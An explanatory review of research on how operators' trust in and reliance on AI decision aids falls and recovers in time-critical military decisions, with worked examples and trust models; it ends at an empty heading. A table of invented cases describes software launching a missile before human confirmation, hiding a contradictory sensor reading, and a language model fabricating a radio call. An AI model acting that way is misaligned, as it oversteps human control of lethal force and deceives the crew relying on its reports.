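# Trust violations and operator reliance on AI in time-critical military decisions

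## What do trust, reliance and time-critical decision mean here?

Armed forces use software to detect possible threats, identify them and recommend a response. Operators often have seconds or minutes to accept or reject its output, which is sometimes wrong. A trust violation occurs when operators see the system fall short of their expectations, for example when a radar display marks a friendly aircraft as an enemy missile. They usually have to keep using the same system afterwards. They may ignore the next true warning if they stop heeding the system, or fire on their own side if they rely on it as much as before.

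Research on the subject comes mostly from human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and much of it predates current AI. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, noted that most studies of trust dealt with conventional automation or older expert systems, and found that few US military research programmes on AI or autonomy studied trust in human-machine teams directly. The vocabulary therefore comes largely from studies of cockpits, factories and control rooms.

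### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, Lee and See defined trust as an attitude: a person expects a human or machine agent to help with their goals when the outcome is uncertain and failure would hurt. Reliance is behaviour. An air-defence operator relies on a system when they fire because the display shows a hostile track, or when they leave a launcher in automatic mode and watch it work.

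Some people object to using the word "trust" for machines, because trust between people involves a judgement about motives and software has none. Balis and O'Neill (2022) recorded this objection in *Trust in AI*, a Royal United Services Institute paper that builds on a report by the defence company QinetiQ. They kept the word but dropped the moral element, so that trust requires only a positive expectation of the system's behaviour.

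Lee and See wrote that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They used a model from social psychology in which beliefs about a system produce an attitude towards it, such as trust. The attitude produces an intention, and the intention produces behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent an operator who trusts a system from using it, for example when there is no time to engage it or when engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and on the operator's confidence in his or her own skill. It can therefore rise while trust stays the same, as when a swamped crew hands more tracks to the automation than it did an hour earlier. Trust can also fall while reliance continues, because the operator has no other source of information or has orders to use the system.

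### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches the system's reliability in the current conditions. Lee and See called trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also defined resolution as how much trust changes when capability changes, and specificity as how much a person trusts or distrusts a particular function or mode rather than the whole system.

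The same software can deserve different degrees of trust in different conditions. Suppose a warning system detects 95% of real threats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless tracks. If half of all tracks are threats, 95% of its warnings are true. If one track in a hundred is a threat, then out of 10,000 tracks the system correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so only about one warning in six is true. An operator who learned to trust the system during a heavy raid would trust it too much on a quiet patrol, even though the software was the same. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) traced much rejection of automation to false alarms of this kind, which often arise because designers set the alarm's threshold without considering how rare the event is.

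Parasuraman and Riley also supplied the standard terms for inappropriate reliance. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it, which includes ignoring a useful system or switching it off. Lee and See gave civilian examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift aground, and operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

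### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is a form of misuse. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from the late 1990s, divides it into commission and omission errors. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite that information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not announce it. The 1995 crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, resembles a commission error. According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), the crew typed part of a beacon's code, the flight computer listed a beacon at Bogotá first, and the crew selected it. The aircraft turned towards Bogotá and hit a mountain.

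Skitka's experiment shows how common both errors can be, at least among students. Eighty undergraduates performed a simulated flight task with 100 events, and half of them had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 among students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, which its users followed 3.92 times on average, although they knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. Even so, students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, against 84 for the others. The experiment counted responses to the aid's errors as they occurred, so it does not show whether students who noticed an error used the aid differently later.

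The opposite failure, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice when following it would give better results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*, a study of people choosing between a human forecaster and a statistical model. Participants were less likely to choose the model after seeing it perform, even when they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes the contrary tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people follow identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm. It treats both attitudes as dependent on context.

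### Four kinds of time-critical decision

A decision is time-critical when the operator has to make it before they can fully check the system's advice. This depends on how long the check would take as well as on the deadline. Two minutes may be enough time to check by radio but not to send a patrol to look.

Engaging an aircraft or missile is the most automated case. Software turns radar returns into tracks (estimates of an object's position, speed and course), assigns each track an identity and ranks the tracks by threat. A decision support system stops there and leaves a person to fire, wait or override the identification. Other systems launch on their own unless the operator intervenes. The time available to decide is roughly the time the target takes to travel from where it is detected to the last point at which a launch can still succeed, minus the time the software needs to form a track.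 This may be minutes for a distant aircraft, but it is seconds for a fast missile that appears low over the horizon.

On the ground, a rifleman, gunner or vehicle commander must tell friend from foe. An identification device sends a coded query that friendly equipment answers, or image-recognition software labels a figure in the sight. The person then decides whether to shoot. A missing answer does not prove that the target is hostile, because the friendly transponder may be broken or the figure may be a civilian. The decision usually takes seconds, because the other side may shoot first or reach cover.

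Strikes on moving targets tend to involve more people and somewhat more time. Software tracks a vehicle or person across video, radar and intercepted signals, and may match the target against a list or estimate who else is nearby. A commander decides whether the target is the right one, whether a strike is lawful and when to release the weapon. The opportunity to strike often lasts minutes, but it can end without warning when the target enters a tunnel or a crowd.

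A person acting on a warning, by contrast, may never see the threat. Software combines data from satellites, radars or other sensors and reports that an attack appears to be under way. The recipient decides whether to pass the warning on, send people to shelter, disperse forces or prepare a response. In a missile attack, the flight time limits this to minutes, and each level of command uses up some of them. An intelligence warning of a coming offensive may allow days, in which case the decision is not time-critical.

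### Advice right or wrong, followed or rejected

In any setting, advice can be right or wrong and the operator can follow or reject it, which gives four possible outcomes. The table illustrates them with software that identifies a track as hostile.

| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance: the crew engages a real attacker | Under-reliance (disuse, algorithm aversion): the attacker gets through |
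| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse, automation bias): the crew fires on a friendly or civilian aircraft | Appropriate rejection: the crew holds its fire |

Cases where the software gives no warning also belong in the table. If there is a real attacker and the crew does nothing, the crew has followed wrong advice and made an omission error.

The table scores decisions after the fact, but a bad outcome does not prove that the operator decided badly. Dzindolet and colleagues used a different standard, under which a rational person relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Let *p* be the probability that the track is hostile, given the software's label and everything else the crew knows. Let *M* be the loss from letting an attacker through and *F* the loss from shooting down a friend. Firing has the lower expected loss when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*)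 × *F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This threshold is one half if the two errors are equally bad, and nine tenths if shooting down a friend is nine times as bad as letting an attacker through. A crew that applies this rule perfectly will still sometimes shoot down a friend, because it cannot always tell in time which tracks are friendly.

Research on AI advice has moved towards a stricter test of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, reports a definition under which people must tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. This is a sensible standard when operators have time to check the advice. When the deadline rules out a full check, they may have little to go on beyond the system's general record, and it would be unfair to attribute every wrong engagement to bias.

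### How researchers measure reliance

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of decisions that match the advice. It counts operators as relying on the system even when they would have reached the same answer alone. The switch fraction avoids this by measuring how often people change their initial answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure shows whether following the advice improved the decision. Raees and Papangelis therefore favour measures that also use the correctness of the first judgement, the advice and the final decision. Two of these, from Schemmer and colleagues (2023), cover only cases where either the first judgement or the advice is correct, but not both. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first judgements that people correct after seeing correct advice, and relative self-reliance is the share of correct first judgements that they keep after seeing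 wrong advice.

An operator's agreement with an aid can fall while decisions improve, as an invented example shows. An operator classifies 100 tracks as hostile or friendly and gets 80 right, while the aid gets 90 right. On 15 tracks only the aid is right, and on 5 only the operator is. An operator who adopts all the advice scores 90% accuracy and 100% agreement, with relative AI reliance of 100% and relative self-reliance of zero. One who always picks the correct answer when the two differ scores 95% on both accuracy and agreement. Only the 20 tracks on which the operator and the aid disagree carry information about the operator's ability to tell good advice from bad, so a short experiment with a reliable aid may reveal very little about that ability.

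Switching can be observed only when people make a first judgement before they see the advice. Twenty of the 22 studies in the review asked for one. Many military displays show the label together with the track, so there is no first judgement to record. Dzindolet and colleagues described experiments of both designs, in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides shown for about three quarters of a second. When students saw an automated detector's result before answering, they erred on 27% of the slides that the detector got wrong and 13% of those it got right, which the researchers read as more misuse than disuse. The figures do not separate errors that the detector caused from errors that the students would have made alone. When students saw the result only after answering, they later chose whether a small reward should depend on their own record or the detector's. Of those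 who had seen the detector's record, errors included, and learned that it was far better than their own, 81% chose their own. Neither design limited the time to answer.

A third kind of evidence is how much a person checks advice before accepting it. Researchers can time how long the person takes to accept it, or count the other sources and options the person examines. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an automated aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received no plan. Checking is harder to interpret under a tight deadline, because a quick acceptance may reflect either confidence in the system or a lack of time.

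Questionnaires measure trust as an attitude, and they cannot replace measures of reliance. Konaev and colleagues list surveys, physiological recordings such as brain activity, and behaviour as ways researchers measure "trust", so two studies that report a change in trust may have measured different things. People's opinion of a system can also differ greatly from how they use it. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's directives were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong directives with accurate gauges in front of them. A survey of their opinions would have pointed to a risk of disuse. People may also reject an aid for reasons other than low trust. In one of the slide experiments, only 23% of the students explained their rejection of the detector by saying that they trusted it less than themselves.

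## What counts as a trust violation in a defence system?

Operators can lose trust only over a failure that they know about or believe has happened. Whether an event violates trust therefore depends on what the operator expected and noticed, as well as on what the system did. A serious software mistake does not violate trust if no one notices it, and operators can lose trust in software that is working correctly if they believe it has failed.

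### Expectation and detection

In Skitka's flight task, a student who missed an event because the aid did not announce it, and who never found out, had no reason to trust the aid less afterwards. Similarly, an air-defence crew whose software fails to show an attacker that then turns back has no reason to trust the software less, because the shift seems uneventful to them.

Correct advice can also look wrong. Suppose the software warns of a cruise missile, and the missile flies into a hillside before anyone sees it. The crew finds nothing and logs a false alarm. Its trust in the software will probably fall, even though the warning was correct.

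People may lose trust without witnessing a failure. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed 71 undergraduates a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter mentioned an accusation that the candidate had filed an incorrect return in her last job, but offered no evidence for it. The students' ratings of her competence and integrity, and their willingness to hire her, fell before she could reply. They were judging a stranger rather than a machine, but a crew that hears from another battery that a new system fired on a friendly aircraft has similarly thin evidence. If the crew believes the story, it already thinks the system has failed to meet its expectations.

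The operator's expectations matter just as much. If a crew has learned in training that about one warning in ten is false, one false warning in the next ten is not a violation, because the crew expected it. If four of the ten were false, the crew could reasonably conclude that the system was worse than promised, since four or more would occur only about 1.3% of the time if the stated rate were correct. An operator who expected the machine to be nearly perfect would feel let down by the first false warning. Psychologists call this expectation of near-perfection the perfect automation schema, and Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues note in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (2022) that it may make people less forgiving of a machine's errors.

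Known limits lower expectations in the same way. The TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a case study on the European Defence Agency's website, follows an imagined drone operator whose aircraft can finish an attack by itself if she loses the signal. The drone's software cannot distinguish friend from foe because both sides use similar equipment. She knows this and keeps the autonomous mode off while flying over her own troops. If she left it on and the drone struck a friendly vehicle, the result would be a disaster, but the software would not have fallen short of her expectations.

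### Why not call every error a violation?

Experimenters often use the term more broadly. In *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, a final report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Alarcon (2021) applied it to whatever a partner did in the game rounds that the researchers had programmed to go wrong. This usage is practical because the violation happens at the same moment for every participant, and researchers can count violations without asking anyone what they noticed. Accident investigators have a similar reason to prefer it, since a system's logs record its outputs but not the crew's impressions of them.

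But people may miss the event or take it for something else. In one of Alarcon's online studies, some participants lent money to a partner who then collected mostly boxes that paid only the partner. Alarcon suspected that participants had rushed through the training or forgotten what the box colours meant. Such people would have seen a loss but no selfishness, yet the broader usage counts them all as having experienced a selfish act. If their trust fell less than expected, a researcher might wrongly conclude that people do not mind selfishness.

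It is better to record the error and the operator's perception separately, as in the table.

| | Crew sees the system fall short | Crew sees nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is wrong** | Justified violation: the crew discovers that a "hostile" track was a friendly transport | Undetected error: an attacker passes unseen and turns back |
| **Output is right** | Unjustified violation: a true warning looks like a false alarm | Normal operation |

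Thompson (2021) drew a similar distinction in a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Influencing Trust in Human and Artificial Intelligence Teaming Through Heuristics*. Thompson compared the user's perception of an AI with its actual condition, and argued that trust can vary independently of the AI's competence. Thompson called the two kinds of mismatch "unjustified trust" and "unjustified mistrust".

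One objection to the narrower definition is that it rewards concealment, because a developer who hides errors from operators also prevents trust violations. That is true, so a low number of violations is not a reliable sign of a good system. An undetected error leaves operators trusting the system too much. If an inquiry reveals a year's errors all at once, the violation occurs when the crew reads the findings, and it may be larger than any single error would have caused.

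### Performance, process and purpose

Trust violations differ according to what operators rely on a system for. Lee and See grouped the grounds for trusting automation into performance (what the system does and how well), process (how it reaches its results) and purpose (why its designers built it). They adapted these categories from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust within organisations, in which people judge one another's ability, integrity and benevolence.

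This invented case shows how each kind might appear to an air-defence crew. A radar near an airfield detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away, approaching at 250 metres a second, so it will arrive in four minutes. Software labels the track for the crew, which controls a missile launcher and has orders to fire only after a person has confirmed that the target is hostile. Each row of the table changes the facts of this case.

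| Kind | Violation | What happens to the track | What the crew had counted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Misidentification | The aircraft is a friendly transport, and the software labels it hostile | A correct identity |
| Performance | Miss | The aircraft is an attacker, and the software raises no alarm | A warning of any attacker in range |
| Performance | False alarm | Birds caused the radar return, and the software warns of an attack | No warning when nothing is coming |
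| Performance | Fabricated content | A language model summarising the track cites a hostile radio call that nobody made | Statements based on real reports |
| Performance | Delay | The correct label appears after the last moment for a successful launch | An answer in time to use it |
| Process | Unexplained route | The software labels the aircraft hostile and gives no reason | A reason to compare with the radar picture |
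| Process | Erratic route | The label flips between friendly and hostile while the aircraft holds its course | The same answer from the same evidence |
| Purpose | Exceeding orders | The software launches a missile before anyone confirms the target | Human control of the launch |
| Purpose | Concealment | The software leaves a second sensor's contradictory reading off the display | Access to evidence that bears on the decision |
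| Purpose | Someone else's goal | A neighbouring command has set the software to save missiles for its own depot, so it ranks the attacker low | A ranking that serves the defence of the airfield |

The kind of trust violation depends on what the crew expected of the system, whatever the technical fault. If a label keeps changing, that is a performance failure for a crew that only wants to know whether to fire, but a process failure for a crew that expected steady reasoning, even if the last label is correct. False alarms and misses are the same kind of violation, although they may affect later behaviour differently.

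Language models make some of these boundaries harder to draw. A fabricated radio call is a performance failure because the statement is false, but it also damages trust in the process, since the crew can no longer assume that a fluent summary is based on real reports. Refusals are even harder to classify. If the model declines to assess the track because it lacks data, the crew may be disappointed in its performance or may think the refusal sensible. If it declines because its supplier has forbidden it to discuss targets, the crew learns that a company's rules can override their commander's orders, which is a matter of purpose. A model that can also send commands could exceed its orders in ways that one limited to writing summaries could not.

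Software can commit a purpose violation without having motives, so the idea is compatible with Balis and O'Neill's definition of trust, from which they removed motive. A system's purpose is the task that its designers and commanders gave it, together with the limits they set. A crew can expect a launcher to stay within those limits without supposing that it means well. The TAID case study includes this expectation in its account of trust, under which the operator must be able to trust the system to follow her organisation's moral and ethical standards as well as to do its task effectively.

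### Competence and integrity

Research on trust between people usually distinguishes violations of competence from violations of integrity. Kim and colleagues defined competence-based trust as the belief that someone has the skills a job requires, and integrity-based trust as the belief that someone keeps to principles the trusting person finds acceptable. Performance violations correspond to competence and most purpose violations to integrity. Process violations could fit either kind. Lee and See pair process with integrity because both concern consistency, but a crew watching a label flip back and forth is more likely to think the software incompetent than dishonest.

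The same event can be either kind of violation, depending on what people think caused it. In their main experiment, with 200 students, Kim and colleagues used two versions of the accusation about the tax return. In one, the accountant was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other, of filing the false return on purpose. The version used changed whether an apology or a denial did more to repair trust. A "friendly" label on an attacker looks like a competence failure if the crew suspects a weak sensor, and more like betrayal if it suspects that someone has tampered with the software.

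Kim and colleagues also explained why one dishonest act should count for more than one poor performance. People believe a skilled worker can have a bad day, so they infer little about skill from a single failure. But they believe an honest person never cheats, so they take one act of cheating as enough to show that someone is dishonest.

This reasoning is weaker for machines. Software does not get tired or lose interest, so if it mislabels a certain kind of aircraft once, it may well do so whenever the same conditions recur. A single performance failure can therefore be strong evidence of a lasting fault. A launcher that fires without permission also reveals a lasting fault, but engineers may be able to find and fix it, whereas they cannot fix a colleague's dishonesty that way. The two kinds of failure are thus more alike in software than in people. Zhang (2021) found some support for this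 in an online experiment on robot failures with 743 observations, in which participants did not distinguish competence from integrity quite as research on people would suggest.

### Experiments that compare the kinds

Alarcon's project for the Air Force (2018–2021) offers an unusually fair comparison of trust violations, because each kind cost participants the same share of their money. Participants acted as bankers who lent money to a "runner", which collected boxes in a virtual maze to earn a return. They believed the runner was a person or, in some studies, a small humanoid robot, but the researchers had recorded every run in advance. After two good rounds, the runner returned only half the loan in rounds three and four. In the ability version, it ran into buildings and wandered into empty areas. In the integrity version, it ran well but paid back less than it had promised. In the benevolence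 version, it collected mainly red boxes, whose earnings it could not share with the banker.

The project tested 953 people online and 204 in person, and recorded their opinions and behaviour after the violations. In an online study with human partners only, poor running reduced trustworthiness ratings and later loans more than the other violations did. Broken promises and selfish collecting had similar effects. In an in-person study that compared human and robot partners, the robot's overall trustworthiness ratings fell further than the human's after ability and benevolence violations, but not after integrity violations. A later online study partly contradicted this, with a steeper fall for the human partner.

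Loans followed a different pattern from ratings. In the in-person study, they fell after every violation, and the results showed no difference between kinds of violation or between human and robot partners. Alarcon nevertheless wrote, in discussing the study, that ability violations had the strongest effect on risk-taking. Alarcon and colleagues published detailed statistics for 44 in-person participants in the project. The kind of violation accounted for 20% of the variation in ability ratings that other factors left unexplained, but only 1% for loans. The sample had about seven people for each combination of partner and violation, and the researchers called it underpowered, so it cannot rule out a real difference in behaviour. Similarly, in *Differential biases in human-human versus human-robot interactions*, Alarcon, Capiola and colleagues (2023) found that participants rated human and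 robot partners differently on all three measures of trustworthiness but did not behave differently towards them.

The ability violation was the easiest to detect, which may be enough to explain its stronger effect. Participants watched the runner hit buildings, but they had to infer a broken promise from the sum that came back. These results therefore do not show that operators mind incompetence more than disobedience. The strange idea of a robot keeping money for itself may also have confused people, as Alarcon and colleagues conceded. The 44 participants lowered their integrity ratings by similar amounts after all three violations, including plain bad running. In Kim's pilot study, an accusation of ignorance likewise lowered ratings of the accountant's honesty. People seem to draw wider conclusions from a failure than its cause justifies.

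Other researchers have studied AI teammates that behave unethically, which is closer to a launcher that exceeds its orders. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human–Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked participants to judge scenarios in which an autonomous teammate recommended actions that followed or violated ethical principles. They reported that violations affected both trust in the teammate and opinions of its ethics, but that only the opinions of its ethics depended on the kind of violation. If that holds for real systems, an operator may consider one breach worse than another but lose about the same amount of trust over either. Reading about a teammate is a weak substitute for working with one, and the study did not measure reliance.

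In *Towards Ethical AI* (Schelble, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), forty teams, each with two participants and one autonomous teammate, completed three simulated missions. In each mission, the teammate did something ethical or unethical and then apologised or denied responsibility. The researchers measured trust in the teammate, trust in the team and team performance. The design compares unethical conduct with ethical conduct, so it cannot show whether an unethical teammate loses more trust than an incompetent one, which a commander choosing between two imperfect systems would want to know.

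A related experiment by Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023), in which a person secretly played the AI, measured monitoring, confidence and fear separately. Separate measures are useful for weapons because an operator can be confident that a missile will hit its target and still be afraid of which target the software will select. A single trust score would average that confidence and fear. None of these experiments used a language model, so they offer little guidance on how a crew would react to a fabricated report or a refusal.

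### Whom does the operator blame?

After a wrong label, the crew has to work out the cause, and the display may not help. In the TAID scenario, the drone's video cuts out several hundred metres short of the target. The operator may not know whether the equipment has broken, the drone has flown out of range, an enemy is jamming it or the AI has failed. Without a teammate watching through another drone, she would not know that the attack had succeeded.

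The cause of an error matters because it indicates when the error is likely to recur. In an invented example, a crew sees 1,000 tracks, 100 of them during enemy jamming. The software mislabels 0.2% of tracks in any conditions, and jamming causes another five errors, making seven in all. A crew that blames the software for all seven will assume an error rate of 0.7% at all times. The true rate is 0.2% without jamming and 5.2% with it, so the crew will trust the software slightly too little when there is no jamming and far too much when there is.

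People often exaggerate the part that character plays in someone's behaviour and neglect the circumstances. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards) tests whether people judge robots in the same way. An operator who judges software like this will blame the system for errors caused by poor radar conditions.

People do not always hold the machine morally responsible. In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023) conducted 14 interviews with experts about autonomous teammates. The pilots they interviewed saw such a teammate partly as a child that cannot bear moral responsibility, and partly as a machine whose reasoning might be too complex to understand. If nobody can blame the machine, responsibility passes to people. Balis and O'Neill observe that as AI matures, the operator is likely to trust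 the system's provider as well as the system. A launcher that fires without permission may therefore reduce trust in its manufacturer, or in the headquarters that fielded it, more than trust in the software.

Enemy deception is the hardest case to judge. Suppose an attacking aircraft copies a friendly transponder's reply, and the software labels it friendly. The software has applied its rule correctly. Whether it has violated the crew's trust depends on whether they relied on it to detect such deception. A crew that knew about the weakness can blame the enemy and double-check friendly labels for as long as the deception continues. But enemy deception is generally a poor excuse for a weapon system's error, because resisting an enemy is part of the system's purpose, and suppliers have an obvious interest in using that excuse. Blaming the system too readily is also dangerous. Thompson proposed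 undermining an adversary's trust in its AI to slow the adversary down, because users who lose trust will either check every output or stop using the system. A few staged false alarms might achieve this without damaging the software.

Software that works as designed can still give wrong results if people supply it with bad data. Suppose a friendly transport is flying in a corridor that staff officers opened at noon, but nobody has updated the software's list of permitted flights since morning. The software doesn't find the transport on the list and labels it hostile. The officers are at fault, and the sensible response is to check the list and keep using the software. Balis and O'Neill's framework can account for this case because it separates trust in a system's inputs from trust in its process and outputs. However, the crew sees only the word "hostile" and will probably blame the software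 unless the display shows the age of the list. The separation is less clear with machine learning. An image recogniser trained on last year's vehicles also has stale data, but the data have shaped the software itself, so the crew cannot fix the problem by loading a new list.

An operator can also cause the failure. Suppose an operator set a filter to hide slow aircraft on an earlier shift, and now a slow attack drone never appears on the screen. An operator who remembers the filter will blame themselves, and no trust violation occurs. If the operator has forgotten it, they will see a miss and trust the software less until an investigator finds the setting. Even then, the operator may fairly say that the designers share the fault if nothing showed that the filter was still on. The TAID case study similarly warns that operators of autonomous systems may not know which mode a system is in or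 what they are expected to do when the mode changes.

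## How far does trust fall after an error, and how does it recover?

When operators notice an error and blame the system for it, their trust usually drops immediately and recovers more slowly. How far it drops depends on the system's record and on what the operators expected of it. Most of the evidence comes from students and other volunteers working with simulated machines, and more of it measures what they said about a machine than whether they kept using it.

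### Faults in a simulated plant

John Lee and Neville Moray did the founding experiments in the early 1990s with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where an operator could run the controls by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. These controllers were conventional automation that acted rather than advised, so relying on one meant handing over part of the job. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), which Moray supervised, describes four experiments with the plant. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and the researchers recorded which controllers the operators used as faults appeared and cleared.

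In the first experiment, a fault reduced trust for several trials. Lee and See note that the largest loss came immediately, with a smaller effect spread over the trials that followed. After an acute failure, such as a breakdown that someone repairs, trust fell and then recovered. During a chronic failure, such as a software bug, trust kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

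Lee and Moray described the loss and recovery of trust with an equation in which trust on each trial depends on trust on the previous trial, the plant's performance and any fault. If nothing else goes wrong, a constant fraction *k* of the lost trust remains from each trial to the next, so after *n* trials *k*ⁿ of the original loss remains. If *k* were 0.6 (an invented figure), 60% of the loss would remain after one trial, 22% after three and 8% after five. An operator with a higher *k* takes longer to regain trust in a controller after engineers have repaired it.

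*Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998) reports that Lee and Moray also tried adding earlier trials to the equation, but this did not improve the fit. Earlier trials still influenced trust, because trust on the last trial already reflected them. Raeth and Reising, working for the US Air Force, adapted the equation to fighter pilots. They added a term for danger, allowed faults of any size, and averaged over several past trials with weights that differed between experienced and inexperienced pilots. They took these additions from the research literature because the plant experiments had been much calmer than combat. Their curves for pilots' trust are predictions that nobody had yet checked against pilots in a cockpit simulator.

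Lee and See report that, in the plant, trust sometimes failed to return to its old level when a controller's reliability improved. They suggest that operators who had taken over by hand could no longer see the controller working. An air-defence crew that switches a launcher to manual would likewise learn nothing more about the automatic mode. But a crew that ignores a label on a radar display can still notice that the label keeps turning out right.

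This loop can magnify small differences between people. An operator who starts with slightly more trust uses the automatic controller, sees it work and trusts it more, while one who starts with slightly less takes manual control and never sees it work. Lee and See use this to explain why some operators in such experiments ended up using only automatic control and others only manual control.

Lee's third experiment repeated the second under different fault conditions, and the equation again described how operators used the controllers. In a related study of another simulated plant, Muir and Moray concluded in 1996 that trust rests first on faith in a machine, then on its dependability and finally on its predictability. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that experiment and records it as failed. Dependability was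 the best predictor of trust throughout that attempt. Long, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?*, reprogrammed the simulation to attempt a fuller replication. The disagreement is about what trust rests on at each stage, and doesn't cast doubt on the finding that trust drops after a fault and gradually returns.

### People who have seen an aid make mistakes

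An aid that gives advice can lose trust quickly too. In three studies by Dzindolet and colleagues, *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), students again searched slides for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. They at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids.

Students who had learned why the aid might err were the exception. They trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. The explanation therefore prevented some disuse but risked causing misuse. It probably changed how the students interpreted errors, since they could attribute a mistake to a known weakness instead of doubting every answer.

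Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 study of algorithm aversion added a comparison with human error. In its five experiments, participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both or neither, and then chose whose future forecasts would determine their pay. Those who had watched the model were reluctant to choose it. Because the choice affected their pay, this is evidence about reliance as well as trust.

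The implications for a radar display are less clear. People who watched the model probably saw it miss repeatedly, because a numerical forecast is almost always off by some amount, whereas a label such as "friendly" is either right or wrong, and a good system is right most of the time. The participants also made their choice without seeing a long run of later successes that might have changed their minds, so the experiments provide little evidence about how trust recovers. The results are consistent with the evidence for algorithm appreciation if the people who preferred an algorithm's advice had not just watched it make mistakes.

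People's trust can also change because they get bored or better at a task, and a control group helps separate these changes from the effect of an error. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human’s trustworthiness*, Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023) had 54 people play two computer games in which they and a virtual robot moved boxes out of a house against the clock. For half of them, the robot failed in the second game. The failure reduced participants' trust in the robot, their liking for it and their own "trustworthiness" towards it, which included their willingness to cooperate. The researchers measured trust after each game but ran no further game after the failure, so this experiment also doesn't show whether trust recovers.

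### A model of loss and recovery

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a formula for how trust changes with experience. It keeps two running totals for each person, *a* for good experiences and *b* for bad ones:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Both totals start above zero because people already have expectations before the first event. Each success adds a fixed amount to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed amount to *b*. For most people, a failure adds more than a success. Trust therefore always lies between 0 and 1, and each event changes it less as the totals grow.

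The formula gives the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that assigns probabilities to values between 0 and 1. The curve narrows as experience accumulates. The model is Bayesian because it starts with the range of starting totals and weights found in earlier participants, then adjusts them to fit the new person's ratings. *TIP* (2023), a later model for teams of several people and robots, uses the same two totals and also updates them when a teammate reports how much they trust a robot.

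Suppose a success adds 1 to *a* and a failure adds 4 to *b*. These weights are illustrative and do not come from Guo and Yang's data. An operator with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2 has trust of 8/10, or 0.80. One failure raises *b* to 6, and trust falls to 8/14, or 0.57. Trust returns to 0.80 when *a* reaches 24, which takes 16 successes.

If the same operator had seen 20 more successes before the failure, *a* would be 28 and *b* would be 2. Trust would start at 0.93 and fall only to 28/34, or 0.82, but it would take 56 successes, bringing *a* to 84, to return to 0.93. In general, the number of successes needed is the ratio of the two weights multiplied by *a*/*b*, here 4 × 14.

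The second operator's trust is more robust than the figure of 56 successes suggests. Even after the failure, it is higher than the first operator's was beforehand. It reaches 0.90 after 26 successes, and the other 30 recover the last 0.03. The more experienced operator would seem slower to forgive if recovery were defined as a return to the exact starting point, but quicker if the test were whether trust was still high.

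Failures change trust more than successes do partly because trust is already high. If successes and failures both had a weight of 1, a failure would still lower the first operator's trust from 0.80 to 0.73, while a success would raise it only to 0.82, because someone who expects a machine to work learns little when it does. The larger effect of failures therefore doesn't by itself show that people give them extra weight. To show that, researchers have to estimate the weights, as Guo and Yang did.

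Unequal weights also affect where trust settles. With the weights used here, modelled trust in a system that succeeds with probability *r* eventually settles at *r* / (*r* + 4(1 − *r*)), which is 0.69 for a system that is right 90% of the time and 0.50 for one that is right 80% of the time. Trust can stay at 0.80 only if the system averages 16 successes for each failure, a reliability of about 94%. In the model, an operator who starts with trust of 0.80 in a 90% reliable system will therefore lose trust over time, even if the system is as reliable as its makers promised.

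Such an operator is not necessarily irrational, because a trust rating may reflect how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. If trust were only an estimate of the chance that the next answer is right, successes and failures should count equally, and 0.69 would be too low for a 90% reliable system. But an operator can believe that a system is right nine times out of ten and still give it a poor rating because the tenth answer could kill someone.

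### What the data support

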